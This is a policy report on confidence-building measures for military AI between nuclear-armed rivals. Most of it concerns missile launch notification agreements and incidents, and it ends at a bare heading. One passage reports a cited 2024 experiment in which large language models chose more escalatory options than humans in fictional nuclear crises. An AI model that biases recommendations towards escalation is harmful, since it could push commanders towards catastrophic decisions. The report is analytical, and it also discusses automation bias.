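# Transparency measures for military AI between nuclear-armed regional rivals: launch notification, data-exchange centres and shared safety protocols

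## What are transparency measures, and why might military AI need them?

A confidence-building measure is a step, often voluntary, by which rival states reduce misunderstanding without limiting their weapons. A transparency measure is a confidence-building measure that gives the other side information, such as the date of a missile test or the location of an exercise. The modern practice dates from the Cold War. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders, which they used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on rules for their navies in international waters. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) traces the diplomatic term "confidence-building measures" to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to notify one another voluntarily of major military activities.

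Diplomats and researchers now propose similar measures for military AI, which ranges from tools for analysis and targeting advice to weapons that select targets themselves. They may be needed most between nuclear-armed neighbours such as India and Pakistan, whose leaders would have at most a few minutes to judge whether a warning was real.

### What the measures do and what they leave alone

Transparency measures, such as notice of a missile test, differ from arms limits, which cap or ban weapons, and from verification, which uses inspection, sensors or other evidence to check that a state's declaration is true. A state that gives notice of a test still carries it out, and no inspector examines the missile. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, makes the same distinction about recent US–Chinese talks. She treats the dialogue as confidence-building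 rather than arms control because it would not restrain either country's AI and has no enforcement.

Not everyone uses the terms this way. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Military confidence building measures* groups verification missions and limits on exercises with hotlines in one repository. *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (Messmer, 2026) counts confidence-building measures as a kind of arms control. The narrow sense is more useful for AI because, as Messmer points out, inspectors can count warheads and missiles, but states will probably refuse to hand over a software codebase. If rivals cannot check a limit on software, they may only be able to exchange information.

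Three instruments from the nuclear field serve as the usual models.

Pre-launch notification is notice that one state gives another before it launches a missile or a space rocket. It guards against mistaking a test for the start of an attack. Radar crews who see a missile rise from a known range at the announced hour have good reason to stay calm. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) says such arrangements still reduce the risk of miscalculation, though this is the board members' judgement rather than a measurement.

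A data-exchange centre is a permanent office, either joint or linked to a counterpart, through which rivals send each other warning data and notifications. It is meant to help officers recognise false alarms. Early-warning systems, which include the satellites, radars and analysts that detect missile launches, go wrong fairly often. According to Scientific American, geese or turbulent air can cause false alarms on radar, and odd reflections of sunlight can do the same on infrared satellites. Through the centre, officers can check a warning by asking what the other side's sensors show, although the answer comes from the suspected attacker.

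A shared safety protocol is a safety rule, test method or technical safeguard that rivals adopt in common or teach each other. It acts earlier than launch notification or a data-exchange centre because it aims to prevent accidents that a rival could misread. If an accident or malfunction still happens, an incident channel can help by giving each side an agreed line for warning the other and answering its questions. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create such a channel for advanced AI.

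### What armed forces use AI for

All nine nuclear-armed states are investing in military AI, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025). Much of that AI has no direct connection to nuclear weapons. Lonergan lists uses ranging from intelligence analysis and targeting recommendations to back-office work, and cites the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East as examples.

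Intelligence analysts use software to sift more sensor data, databases and public material than any staff could read. A decision-support system analyses information and also recommends actions to a human commander. SIPRI distinguishes descriptive functions, which lay out the situation, from predictive ones, which anticipate events, and prescriptive ones, which propose a course of action. Prediction works well when physics determines the outcome, such as where a ballistic missile will land. It works much less well for an adversary's intentions, which are usually what a leader in a crisis most wants to know.

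An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. SIPRI reports that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, though "AI-enabled" can mean only that AI helps with navigation. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

AI also has uses in early warning and in nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which a state manages its nuclear weapons and orders or prevents their use. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the US, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI tools into both conventional and nuclear command systems to process more information faster. By mid-2025, just over half of the nuclear-armed states had said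 explicitly that humans would keep control of decisions on nuclear use. But SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* points out that states have not agreed on what human control means. A promise about the final decision also does not cover the analysis that leads up to it.

Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that the military consequences of AI depend more on the organisations using it than on any single model. Training, doctrine and routine determine how much weight military staff give to a machine's advice. A rival that learned which model an army had bought would still not know much about how that army would behave in a crisis.

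### How AI could widen a conflict that nobody meant to widen

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows more severe through accident or misreading, without either side intending it. SIPRI uses the term more narrowly, for a deliberate act that unexpectedly crosses a rival's threshold, and calls escalation "accidental" when the act itself was mistaken or unauthorised. The rival state can seldom tell which has occurred.

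The most familiar worry is that military AI leaves people less time to decide. Suppose one army adopts software that finds targets and proposes strikes in minutes instead of hours. Its rival must expect a faster attack, so it shortens its own procedures by having fewer people review warnings and preparing responses in advance. If an ambiguous signal then arrives during a crisis, the duty staff have a machine's assessment, no time to test it, and a tendency towards automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output without scrutiny. SIPRI notes that even operators who fully understand a system's logic may be unable to check its output when the data are complex and the deadline is close. Kimball describes the same situation for a more senior commander, who receives a list of computer-generated options that leaves out the more inventive ones. In the best-known case of a human check that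 worked, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to report what turned out to be a false nuclear alarm.

However, software that could tell a missile from a flock of geese within seconds would give leaders more time to decide, if they used it to deliberate. Speed also matters less where weapons cannot be launched immediately. India and China, which both declare that they will not use nuclear weapons first, typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. This leaves more time to discover a false alarm than in Russia or the United States, which keep forces ready to launch within minutes on warning.

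A malfunction can cause escalation even without time pressure. For example, the image-recognition software on an armed drone patrolling a disputed border might mistake a supply convoy for a missile battery, leading the drone to attack. The army that owns the drone knows, or will learn after a few hours with the logs, that nobody ordered the strike. The army under attack sees only the burning vehicles, so its commanders look for a motive, find a plausible one, and retaliate. A message blaming the software would do little to convince them, because a government that had ordered the strike could send the same message.

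The drone in that example is invented, but its faults are familiar. SIPRI lists brittleness (failure in conditions that differ from the training data), misidentified threats, and attacks by an adversary that corrupt a machine-learning system, which means a third party might have caused the error. The observing side can also make the mistake, if its decision-support system misclassifies an exercise as preparation for war. In a 2024 experiment that SIPRI cites, large language models working through fictional nuclear crises often chose more escalatory options than human participants did. The experiment is weak evidence about any system now in service, because the scenarios were made up and the models are old, but it shows that a tool's recommendations can be biased in one direction without its users knowing why.

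Uncertainty about what a rival's system can do is dangerous even without haste or error. Nuclear deterrence depends on some weapons surviving a first strike, which is why states move missiles around on trucks and hide submarines at sea. AI that searches satellite images and other sensor data might find them. A government that cannot tell how well its rival's system works has to assume that it may work very well. In a crisis, the government may scatter its launchers, raise their alert level or, in the extreme case, fire before it loses them. The rival's analysts then see launchers moving and conclude that an attack is coming.

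SIPRI thinks that fear of AI-assisted strikes on nuclear forces may exceed the actual capability for some time, because destroying hardened and dispersed forces still takes a great many weapons, and large, varied arsenals will probably survive. Smaller and less diverse forces may become more vulnerable, and SIPRI names India, Pakistan and North Korea among the states that have them. A state that trusts its targeting software may also be more willing to strike nuclear forces with conventional weapons. Kimball writes that India attacked nuclear-weapons-related infrastructure in its 2025 conflict with Pakistan, though he does not say that AI guided the strike.

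Each of these paths depends on one side not knowing something about the other, which is the basic case for transparency. The United Nations board suggests applying older measures to AI, including incident notices and common testing standards. The analogy with missiles is imperfect. A launch is a single event that foreign radars can detect, so other states soon discover a false notice. They cannot observe a software update from outside, so a state could misdescribe one for years.

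### The regional rivalries

The nuclear-armed regional powers are India, Pakistan, Israel (which does not declare its arsenal) and North Korea. India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistani territory. India's other nuclear-armed rival, China, has more than 600 warheads according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026), roughly twice the estimate for 2020. Israel's main adversary, Iran, has no nuclear weapons, but it has a nuclear programme, and Israel and the United States have tried to destroy its facilities. North Korea faces South Korea, a US ally without nuclear weapons of its own, and shows no interest in slowing its work on nuclear-capable missiles. In the Israeli–Iranian and Korean rivalries, only one side has nuclear weapons, so the two sides have very different things to hide.

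The main difference between these pairs and Washington and Moscow is distance. Lewis, in *Night of Murder*, puts the flight of a Soviet intercontinental missile to the United States at about thirty minutes. A Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes, and an Indian Pralay would strike Islamabad in less than six. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculated that the flight could take as little as five minutes. They estimated that radar or satellites would, at best, give enough warning to confirm that the signal was genuine, and would leave leaders no time to consult. According to Scientific American, a radar of the kind India has imported from Israel could detect a missile and determine its course within 110 seconds of launch, which would leave about three minutes of a five-minute flight. American scientists once needed eight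 minutes to establish that a warning of a Soviet launch was false.

Mian and colleagues concluded that any response based on warning would have to be predetermined and automatic, and that a policy of launching on warning would therefore carry a significant likelihood of accidental nuclear war. Automated analysis could save seconds in those five minutes, but not enough for a cabinet to meet.

Borders also matter. Where soldiers and drones from both sides operate along a disputed line, as they do between India and Pakistan, a small accident can happen at any time and immediately become political. Israel and Iran share no border, and their problem is missiles and air strikes. SIPRI mentions that being close can also restrain leaders, who may hesitate to use nuclear weapons on a neighbour when the fallout could drift back to their own country.

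Dual-capable missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. SIPRI's example is Russia's Iskander, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have such missiles too. Radar can track a missile but can't show which warhead it carries. A government with half an hour of warning might wait for the impact to find out, but one with six minutes may have to guess whether its survival is at stake and act on that guess.

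Regional rivals also have less diplomatic contact. Messmer calls the US–Russian arms control relationship the most established between any nuclear-armed states, and for decades its treaties brought inspections and regular data exchanges. India and Pakistan have hotlines and an arrangement for notifying each other of missile tests, but Israel and Iran have no diplomatic relations. The UN board observes that existing measures on the Korean Peninsula have progressively lost their force.

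The US–Russian relationship has deteriorated. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving them with no agreed limits for the first time in more than fifty years. In November 2026 the US, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The UN board found that confidence-building measures weaken when states abandon the agreements they are tied to, and that stand-alone measures tend to lose participants. Its evidence for the second finding came partly from a voluntary UN scheme for reporting military spending, so that finding may not apply to two neighbours with an urgent interest in each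 other's missiles. India and Pakistan, which have no treaty limiting their arsenals, have had to rely on stand-alone measures.

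## How does advance notice of missile launches work, and when has it failed?

The United States and Russia no longer limit their nuclear forces by treaty, but each still tells the other before it tests a long-range missile. They do so under a 1988 agreement of six short articles, which has outlasted the arms treaties the two governments were negotiating at the time. Later arrangements borrowed from its terms.

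### The 1988 agreement

Washington and Moscow took almost two decades to agree to notify each other of long-range missile launches in any direction. From 1971 each had to announce a planned launch only if the missile would leave national territory and fly towards the other. In 1982 President Reagan proposed notice of all long-range test launches, but Soviet negotiators refused to discuss this apart from a full arms treaty. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a history of launch notification funded by the British government, describes how the two sides took the measure out of the unfinished treaty in May 1988. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the Soviet side then accepted the idea on a Sunday, with a draft very similar to the American one, and the foreign ministers signed the agreement two days later.

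The agreement covers intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which fly from land to another continent, and ballistic missiles launched from submarines. At least 24 hours ahead, the state planning a launch must give the date, the launch area and the impact area. It must give a precise location for a launch from land, but only a general stretch of sea for a submarine launch, to avoid revealing the submarine's position. It describes the impact area by geographic coordinates, and lists several areas if the missile carries several warheads. The state sends the notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that the two governments had agreed to set up the year before.

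A launch notice is valid for four days, counting from the announced date. The agreement, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), does not require a state to report a cancellation, or a postponement within those four days. Suppose Moscow announces a launch from Plesetsk, in northern Russia, towards the Kamchatka peninsula, starting on a Wednesday. The office in Washington passes the notice to the crews who watch the early-warning satellites. If a satellite detects a hot exhaust plume over Plesetsk on Thursday, the crew can match the place and date to the notice, then compare the missile's course with the announced impact area. If Russian engineers find a fault and cancel the test, Russia does not have to report it. The notice expires on Saturday night, and a launch on Sunday would need a new one.

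The agreement does not cover shorter-range ballistic missiles, cruise missiles or launches by other countries. The notifying country need not name the missile type or report after the launch. The START I treaty of 1991 added the type name and extended notice to flights in which the missiles the agreement covers carry objects into the upper atmosphere or space. It also gave each side access to the other's telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits in flight, but those rules lapsed in December 2009. In 2000 the two governments signed an agreement for a much broader system, with reports before and after each launch and coverage of space rockets, but they never put it into effect.

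Pilots and sailors get separate public warnings. The aviation version, the NOTAM (notice to airmen), marks an area to avoid for a set time and need not identify the hazard as a missile. China regularly issues such warnings for missile tests and space launches, and Alberque and colleagues call them pre-launch notification in all but name. That seems generous, because although a radar crew can often guess why an area of ocean is closed, the government has not told anyone what it will launch or from where.

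### Russia, China and the Hague Code

Russia wanted a launch notification agreement with China because most Chinese ICBM tests fly north or north-east, towards Russian territory, and Moscow worried about how little Beijing disclosed about them. The two governments signed one in October 2009.

The widest arrangement is the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, a voluntary political commitment from 2002. Its subscribers exchange launch notices and yearly declarations among themselves in confidence. nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) counts 145 subscribers and notes that the Code sets no clear deadline for notices and does not firmly define which missiles and space rockets require them.

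| | US–Soviet agreement (1988) | Russia–China agreement (2009) | Hague Code of Conduct (2002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches covered | ICBMs and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, in any direction | Ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km, in listed directions; space rockets | Ballistic missiles and space rockets, loosely defined |
| Minimum notice | 24 hours | 24 hours | None |
| Contents | Date, launch area, impact area | Category, date, time and launch area; also impact area for missiles, direction for space rockets | Generic class, launch window, launch area, planned direction |
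| How long a notice is valid | 4 days | 14 days | The window that the launching state gives |
| Report after the launch | None | Within 48 hours | Yearly totals |
| Channel | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Directly between the two governments | Secure platform for subscribing states |

The Russian–Chinese agreement covers launches only in certain directions. China announces missiles it fires to the west, north-west, north and north-east, and Russia announces those it fires to the east, north-east, south and south-east. A Chinese missile fired south-east into the Pacific therefore falls outside the agreement. Alberque and colleagues doubt that direction still matters much, because in 2021 China tested a weapon that travels part of the way round the Earth and could reach Russia even if launched in the opposite direction.

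The agreement also has special rules for launches within five minutes or within an hour of each other, which could look more like an attack than a single test would. Unusually for a transparency measure, it lets each side conduct one launch without notice during the first five years, and two a year after that. This exemption probably made the rest easier to sign, but it also means that a Russian officer who sees an unannounced Chinese launch can't be sure that China has broken the agreement.

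The Hague Code covers many more states and requires less of each. India and South Korea subscribe, but most of the regional rivals (China, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel and Iran) do not. Even the Code's founders were slow to comply. The United States withheld its notices while waiting for the broader system with Russia. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any. The United States started in 2010, and *US agrees to announce missile launches* in The Moscow Times reported that Washington hoped Russia would reciprocate.

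The 1988 notices continued throughout that quarrel. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states tend to last, while broad and intrusive ones tend to fail. The sample is small, and the durable agreements may have lasted because they required so little. Even that explanation would be useful to anyone drafting a new agreement between states that distrust each other.

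### What still operates

All these arrangements appear to be working in late 2026, though the evidence is mostly indirect because governments keep the notices confidential. The US State Department said in 2025 that the 1988 agreement remains in force independently of New START, and Russia says it kept sending notices after it stopped implementing New START in February 2023. Neither side has publicly accused the other of a breach since New START expired. In August 2026, nonproliferation.eu described both countries as still fulfilling the 1988 agreement and listed the Russia–China agreement and the 2005 India–Pakistan agreement as operational. Russia and China have extended theirs until December 2030.

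One of the Russian notices was for an attack. In November 2024 Russia told the United States in advance that it would fire an Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile, and then struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with it. Washington learned from the notice that the missile was not headed for the United States, which is what matters most to a warning crew, whether the launch is a test or a strike on another country.

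### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had informed Russia and other countries weeks before, but the crews of Russia's early-warning radar did not know about it. They saw a multi-stage rocket climbing fast from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines might operate. Alberque and colleagues write that Russian officers mistook it for an attack with US submarine-launched missiles.

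The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal through which a Russian president can authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes, Russian officers tracking the rocket by radar saw that it would land well outside Russia, and Russia did not retaliate. The rocket fell into the sea near Spitsbergen. Specialists still disagree about how serious the danger was.

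Norway sent the notice to Russia through ordinary diplomatic channels, but Russian officials did not get it to the people watching the radar. The 1988 agreement did not apply to a Norwegian research rocket, because it covers only American and Soviet missiles. The notice therefore did not go through the one office in Moscow whose staff routinely handled launch notices. The collapse of the post-Soviet military may also have contributed. Alberque and colleagues count the incident among several crises that followed it.

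A launch notice can fail to prevent a false alarm if it never reaches the radar operators. For example, a foreign ministry might receive a letter about a scientific experiment, with a launch window weeks away and no exact date, and not tell the radar station because nobody at the ministry thinks of it as a military matter. A notification agreement can name the sending and receiving offices, but the receiving state has to arrange for notices to reach its own radar stations, and its rival cannot see whether it has done so. The same failure could occur in an automated warning system, because software that classifies radar tracks can take account of a notice only if someone has entered it into the data that the software reads.

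### China's Pacific tests

China notified other countries before it test-fired an ICBM more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific on 25 September 2024, its first such flight over that ocean since 1980. It said it had told "relevant countries", which according to press reports were the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. French Polynesia complained that it had not been told. In May 2026, Alberque and colleagues still saw the notice as a hopeful sign that might encourage Beijing to negotiate a formal agreement with Washington.

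The next test came at 12:01 p.m. on 6 July 2026, when a nuclear-powered submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead towards the high seas of the Pacific, according to Xinhua's *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026). The navy again said that it had notified relevant countries in advance.

Four governments confirmed that they had received word.

- The United States heard a few hours before the launch, a State Department official said in Reuters' *China gave little notice, detail to US before July 6 missile test* (2026), and the notice lacked detail. In August another American official spoke of "two hours' notice at best" for the countries that China had told.
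- Japan learned of the launch that morning. CNA's *日媒：東京曾要求中國射飛彈勿通過日上空 未獲理會* (2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on the Japanese agency Kyodo, adds that Tokyo asked China to keep the missile away from Japanese airspace and got no answer.
- New Zealand's foreign minister, Winston Peters, complained that China had carried out the test "within hours of informing us".
- Australia confirmed that it had received notice, but its foreign minister, Penny Wong, called the launch destabilising.

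The Straits Times' *China missile test alarms Pacific powers* (2026) reported that the Chinese authorities had also warned Japan's coast guard on 5 July that space debris might fall in Japan's exclusive economic zone. It is unclear whether this warning referred to the missile. If it did, Japanese sailors knew a day ahead that something might fall, but their government did not yet know what it was.

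The people nearest the impact area seem to have been served worst by the notice. The American official said in August that China had not warned every country that the test might affect. Accounts differ on where the missile landed. Nonproliferation.eu cites Taiwanese sources for a point about 300 kilometres east of Tonga, while *China warned Pacific missile sparks 'strong concerns'* (Ikonomou, 2026) places it near Tuvalu. The test raised fears of a tsunami in Tuvalu, according to PINA's *Island nation Tuvalu feared tsunami from China missile test* (2026). China had announced temporary restrictions on shipping and air traffic around the test area, but islanders can learn very little from such a warning about what they will see or hear.

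There is no sign that anyone mistook the launch for an attack, so in that narrow sense the notice worked, or at least did no harm. A few hours are enough to alert a radar crew if the message goes straight to it, but not for a government to consult its neighbours, question the flight path or warn remote islands. The Norwegian case also suggests that a message cannot be relied on to get through a foreign ministry, a defence ministry and a military headquarters in two hours.

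Chinese officials did not dispute the timing. A defence ministry spokesperson said the notice showed the armed forces' "openness and transparency", and the foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said China had released information in a timely manner, but neither gave a specific time. China Daily's *China rejects US criticism over missile test notification* (2026) reported that Mao accused the United States of a double standard because it launches strategic missiles from submarines every year.

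### The statements of 2026

On 11 August, 41 governments, including the United States, responded with a joint statement at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) gives the full text, which refers to "recent missile testing activity in the Pacific area" without naming China. The signatories asked every country that launches ICBMs, submarine-launched ballistic missiles or space rockets to provide at least 24 hours' notice. The notice should give the generic class of the missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction.

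That list comes directly from the Hague Code, and the deadline matches the one in the 1988 agreement. The 41 governments asked for clear warnings to pilots and sailors, covering the area where the missile is expected to land, rather than the impact coordinates that Washington and Moscow give each other. A state could accept these terms without joining the Code or signing a treaty. The governments also argued that giving notice does not constrain anyone's military development.

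China rejected the statement the same day. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, said that China is not bound by the Hague Code because it does not subscribe to it. He argued that China had notified the United States and others in advance as a goodwill gesture, and that Washington was now holding the gesture against it. *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also reports that Li accused the United States of neglecting its own launch-notification duties.

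Li is right about the Code. His complaint about American neglect also has some basis, since the United States withheld its notices for eight years. His claim that China has conducted only three ICBM tests is harder to accept. It matches the flights into the Pacific in 1980, 2024 and 2026, but Alberque and colleagues describe a long practice of ICBM tests towards the north and north-east. They also cite a US Defense Department finding that China tested more ballistic missiles of all kinds in 2021 than the rest of the world combined.

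A notification rule would require little of China, but Alberque and colleagues suggest that Beijing resists one because it fears American intelligence would learn from a notice when to switch on its sensors, and because regular notices would draw attention to how often China tests. They add that Chinese officials suspect risk-reduction measures encourage the United States to act more boldly near China's coast. Washington and Beijing also lack the geographical incentive that moved Russia, since China seldom fires eastward and American tests in the Pacific do not fly towards China. These are inferences about Beijing's motives, but they are consistent with its willingness to announce individual launches without committing to announce future ones.

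Proposals to bring China into a standing arrangement predate the July submarine test. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, called for a launch notification regime among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, describing it as "simply common sense", Breaking Defense reported. France, Britain and the United States made a joint proposal on launch notice in May 2026. By August China had accepted no general duty to notify. Public pressure may have made it harder for Beijing to agree, because a voluntary gesture had drawn a rebuke from 41 governments.

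### What a missing notice means

When most launches come with a notice, a launch without one looks more suspicious. Suppose, for illustration, that one launch in 10,000 is an attack, attackers never give notice, and states fail to announce 5% of their tests. For every attack, warning crews will then see about 500 unannounced tests. An unannounced launch therefore has about a 0.2% chance of being an attack, compared with 0.01% for launches overall.

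Now suppose that states become more careful and miss only 0.1% of their tests. The same 10,000 launches include one attack and about ten unannounced tests, so an unannounced launch is an attack about 9% of the time. In general, if *a* is the share of launches that are attacks and *u* is the share of tests that go unannounced, the chance that an unannounced launch is an attack is

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *u*).

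Notices cut the number of unexplained launches crews face from about 500 to about eleven, and under these assumptions every launch with a notice is harmless. But each unexplained launch now gives a crew far more reason for alarm than before, even though there is still a ten-in-eleven chance that someone forgot to send a notice or pass it on.

A crisis makes this worse. If officers believe that one launch in 1,000 is an attack, the figures rise to about 2% with careless notice and 50% with careful notice. The true share of attacks is unknown, so these percentages are not estimates of real danger. But they show that a state cannot judge a notification agreement only by how many notices it produces. The better the rivals keep to the agreement, the more they need a quick way to ask about an unannounced launch.

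By contrast, the Russia–China agreement exempts two launches a year from notification. This leaves some tests unexplained, but it also means an unannounced launch could have an innocent explanation. Notices about military AI would raise the same difficulty as launch notices. If a state reliably reported its drone malfunctions, its rival would have more reason to treat an unreported drone attack as deliberate.

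### Could an attacker send a false notice?

The example assumed that attackers never give notice. An attacker could exploit that belief by announcing a test, waiting for the other side's crews to relax, and then launching a real attack. Alberque and colleagues raise a similar concern about the India-Pakistan agreement, which allows several launches within one announced window and so might let a state hide a surprise attack among its tests.

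In the numerical example, suppose half of all attackers sent a false notice. With 5% of tests unannounced, about one in 19,000 launches with a notice would be an attack, compared with one in 10,000 launches in general. A notice would therefore only about halve the chance that a launch was an attack. If every attacker sent one, it would offer no reassurance.

However, a false notice of a missile test is hard to keep up. The sender has to name a launch area and a time, and under the 1988 agreement an impact area as well. A ballistic missile mostly coasts once its engines burn out, so defenders can use radar to work out roughly where it will land. If it is heading for a capital instead of an empty patch of ocean, they will know before it arrives. In 1995, Russian officers concluded from the Norwegian rocket's path alone that it was not a threat, without having seen the notice.

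If China fears that American intelligence could use a notice to learn when to watch, an attacker using a notice to disguise a strike should fear the same, since the victim could point its sensors at the right place on the right day. The notice would also account for only the launches it described. A strike meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces would usually need many missiles from many places, and a notice broad enough to cover them all would itself cause alarm.

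How well the check works depends on how precise the notice must be. A four-day window gives only a rough launch time, and the 14 days that Russia and China allow are less precise still. A submarine's launch area may be a large piece of sea. The Hague Code requests the planned direction but not the impact area, so a radar crew has less to compare. Weapons that manoeuvre in flight, or travel part of the way round the Earth before coming down, make it harder to predict the target from the early part of the path.

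Checking a missile's course against its launch notice also takes time. A crew tracking an intercontinental missile can determine its course and still leave leaders most of the warning time. Flights between India and Pakistan are much shorter, so little time would remain once radar had shown whether the missile's course matched the notice.

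## What have notification agreements done for India and Pakistan?

The missile test agreement that India and Pakistan signed on 3 October 2005 requires notice of tests and keeps test flights away from the border, which helps radar crews slightly more than notice alone would. It has stayed in force through every crisis since, including four days of missile and drone strikes in May 2025. It is much harder to show whether the agreement made those crises less dangerous, because the worst incidents have mostly involved weapons or events it does not cover.

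### What the 2005 agreement requires

The *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires each government to notify the other before it tests any surface-to-surface ballistic missile from land or sea. Each must give notice at least three days before the start of a five-day launch window. The agreement sets no minimum range, so it covers short-range battlefield missiles as well as those that can cross a continent.

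The launch site and planned flight path must be at least 40 km from the International Boundary and from the Line of Control, the ceasefire line that divides Kashmir. The missile may not cross either line, and the planned impact area must be at least 75 km from both. Many accounts give 70 km for the impact area. That figure appears in an unsigned copy of the agreement, the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012), which may reproduce a draft.

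These distances partly serve the purpose of a notice. If a crew sees a ballistic missile inside the 40 km strip and heading for the border, it is either not a test or a test that has gone wrong. The strip gives the crew almost no extra time, though, because a missile travelling at two kilometres a second crosses it in 20 seconds.

The notices contain little information. The sender names the two governments, gives the first and last days of the launch window, and affirms that the launch site, impact area and flight path respect the agreed distances. The form has no space for the missile type, launch site or impact area. Under their 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow tell each other the location as well as the date. Indian and Pakistani officers have to work out the location from the public warnings to pilots and ships, which the 2005 agreement also requires.

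India and Pakistan send the notice through their foreign offices and high commissions, as Commonwealth countries call their embassies to one another. Norway's notice went astray on a similar diplomatic route in 1995. Three days' notice allows more time for delays than the few hours China gave before its Pacific test in July 2026, but the agreement does not require either foreign office to pass the notice on to a radar station.

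Both governments must keep the notices confidential. The two sides are supposed to consult every year on how the agreement is working and on possible amendments. It renews automatically every five years, and either side can leave with six months' written notice.

### Why cruise missiles were left out

The 2005 agreement covers only ballistic missiles, which coast to their targets along a predictable path. It excludes cruise missiles, which fly under power all the way and can change course. Arms Control Today's *India, Pakistan Sign Missile Notification Pact* quotes a Pakistani embassy official as saying that the limits reflected "mutual reservations". The official said the list of missiles was what the two countries could feasibly commit to, and hoped they would gradually move towards something broader.

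The official did not say what the reservations were, but both governments were developing weapons that they may have preferred not to announce. Pakistan had tested its first cruise missile on 11 August, less than two months before the signing. India tested two surface-to-air missiles, another type the agreement did not cover, on the day of the signing. A notice about a cruise missile would also be harder to check against its flight path.

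### How well the two sides have complied

Because the notices are confidential, outsiders learn about them mainly when somebody complains. The known complaints come from Pakistan, which may mean that India is less careful or only that Pakistan is more willing to protest.

The first concerned an older and looser commitment, a memorandum the two governments signed at Lahore in February 1999 that provided for notice of ballistic missile tests. On 26 March 2003 Pakistan's foreign office said that India had tested a Prithvi, a short-range missile, without telling it. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Pakistan had notified India the day before of a test of its own Abdali missile. India had given notice of a Prithvi test in December 2002, which a technical fault then prevented, and of an Agni test in January 2003. India was evidently giving notice of some tests but not others.

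The 2005 agreement defined the duty to notify more exactly, but lapses continued. The Stimson Center's policy memo *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) records that India tested a submarine-launched ballistic missile in 2016 without notice. It also reports that both countries have failed to announce short-range missile tests, though it acknowledges that accounts conflict on this point. Overall, it rates compliance as regular, with caveats.

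On 11 March 2024 India flew an Agni-5 with several independently targetable warheads for the first time. Three days later a Pakistani spokesperson, Mumtaz Zahra Baloch, said that India had sent a notice but not the required three days in advance, according to The Week's *Pakistan urges India to comply with stipulated timeline of flight testing*. The late notice probably created little danger, since the missile took off from an island on India's east coast, far from Pakistan. The complaint is also evidence that the system was working, because it confirms that a notice arrived. The Agni-5 can reach northern China, but the 2005 agreement gives China no right to be notified of launches.

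It is difficult to establish what has happened since the fighting of May 2025. The agreement came up for its fourth automatic renewal on 3 October 2025, less than five months after the ceasefire. Either government could have let it lapse then, but neither seems to have done so, as nonproliferation.eu still listed it as operational in August 2026. That shows the agreement survived, but not that officials are still sending the notices. On 13 October 2026 Pakistan tested an extended-range version of the Fatah-2, a ballistic missile from the family it had fired at India the year before. Xinhua's *Pakistan successfully tests Fatah-2 extended-range ballistic missile* (2026) does not mention any notice to India, but a short news report based on a military press release might well leave that out, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

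The best argument that the notices changed how the two sides behaved rests on a comparison in the Stimson Center memo. During the military standoff of 2001–02, Pakistan tested three missiles in quick succession, which alarmed India and set off hurried diplomacy in Western capitals. After the agreement, neither country tested missiles in response to the Mumbai attacks of 2008 or the Balakot crisis of 2019. But the memo warns against crediting the agreement for this restraint, and the restraint did not last. Pakistan's military announced two missile tests in the first week of May 2025, days before the fighting began.

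### The missile that India launched by accident

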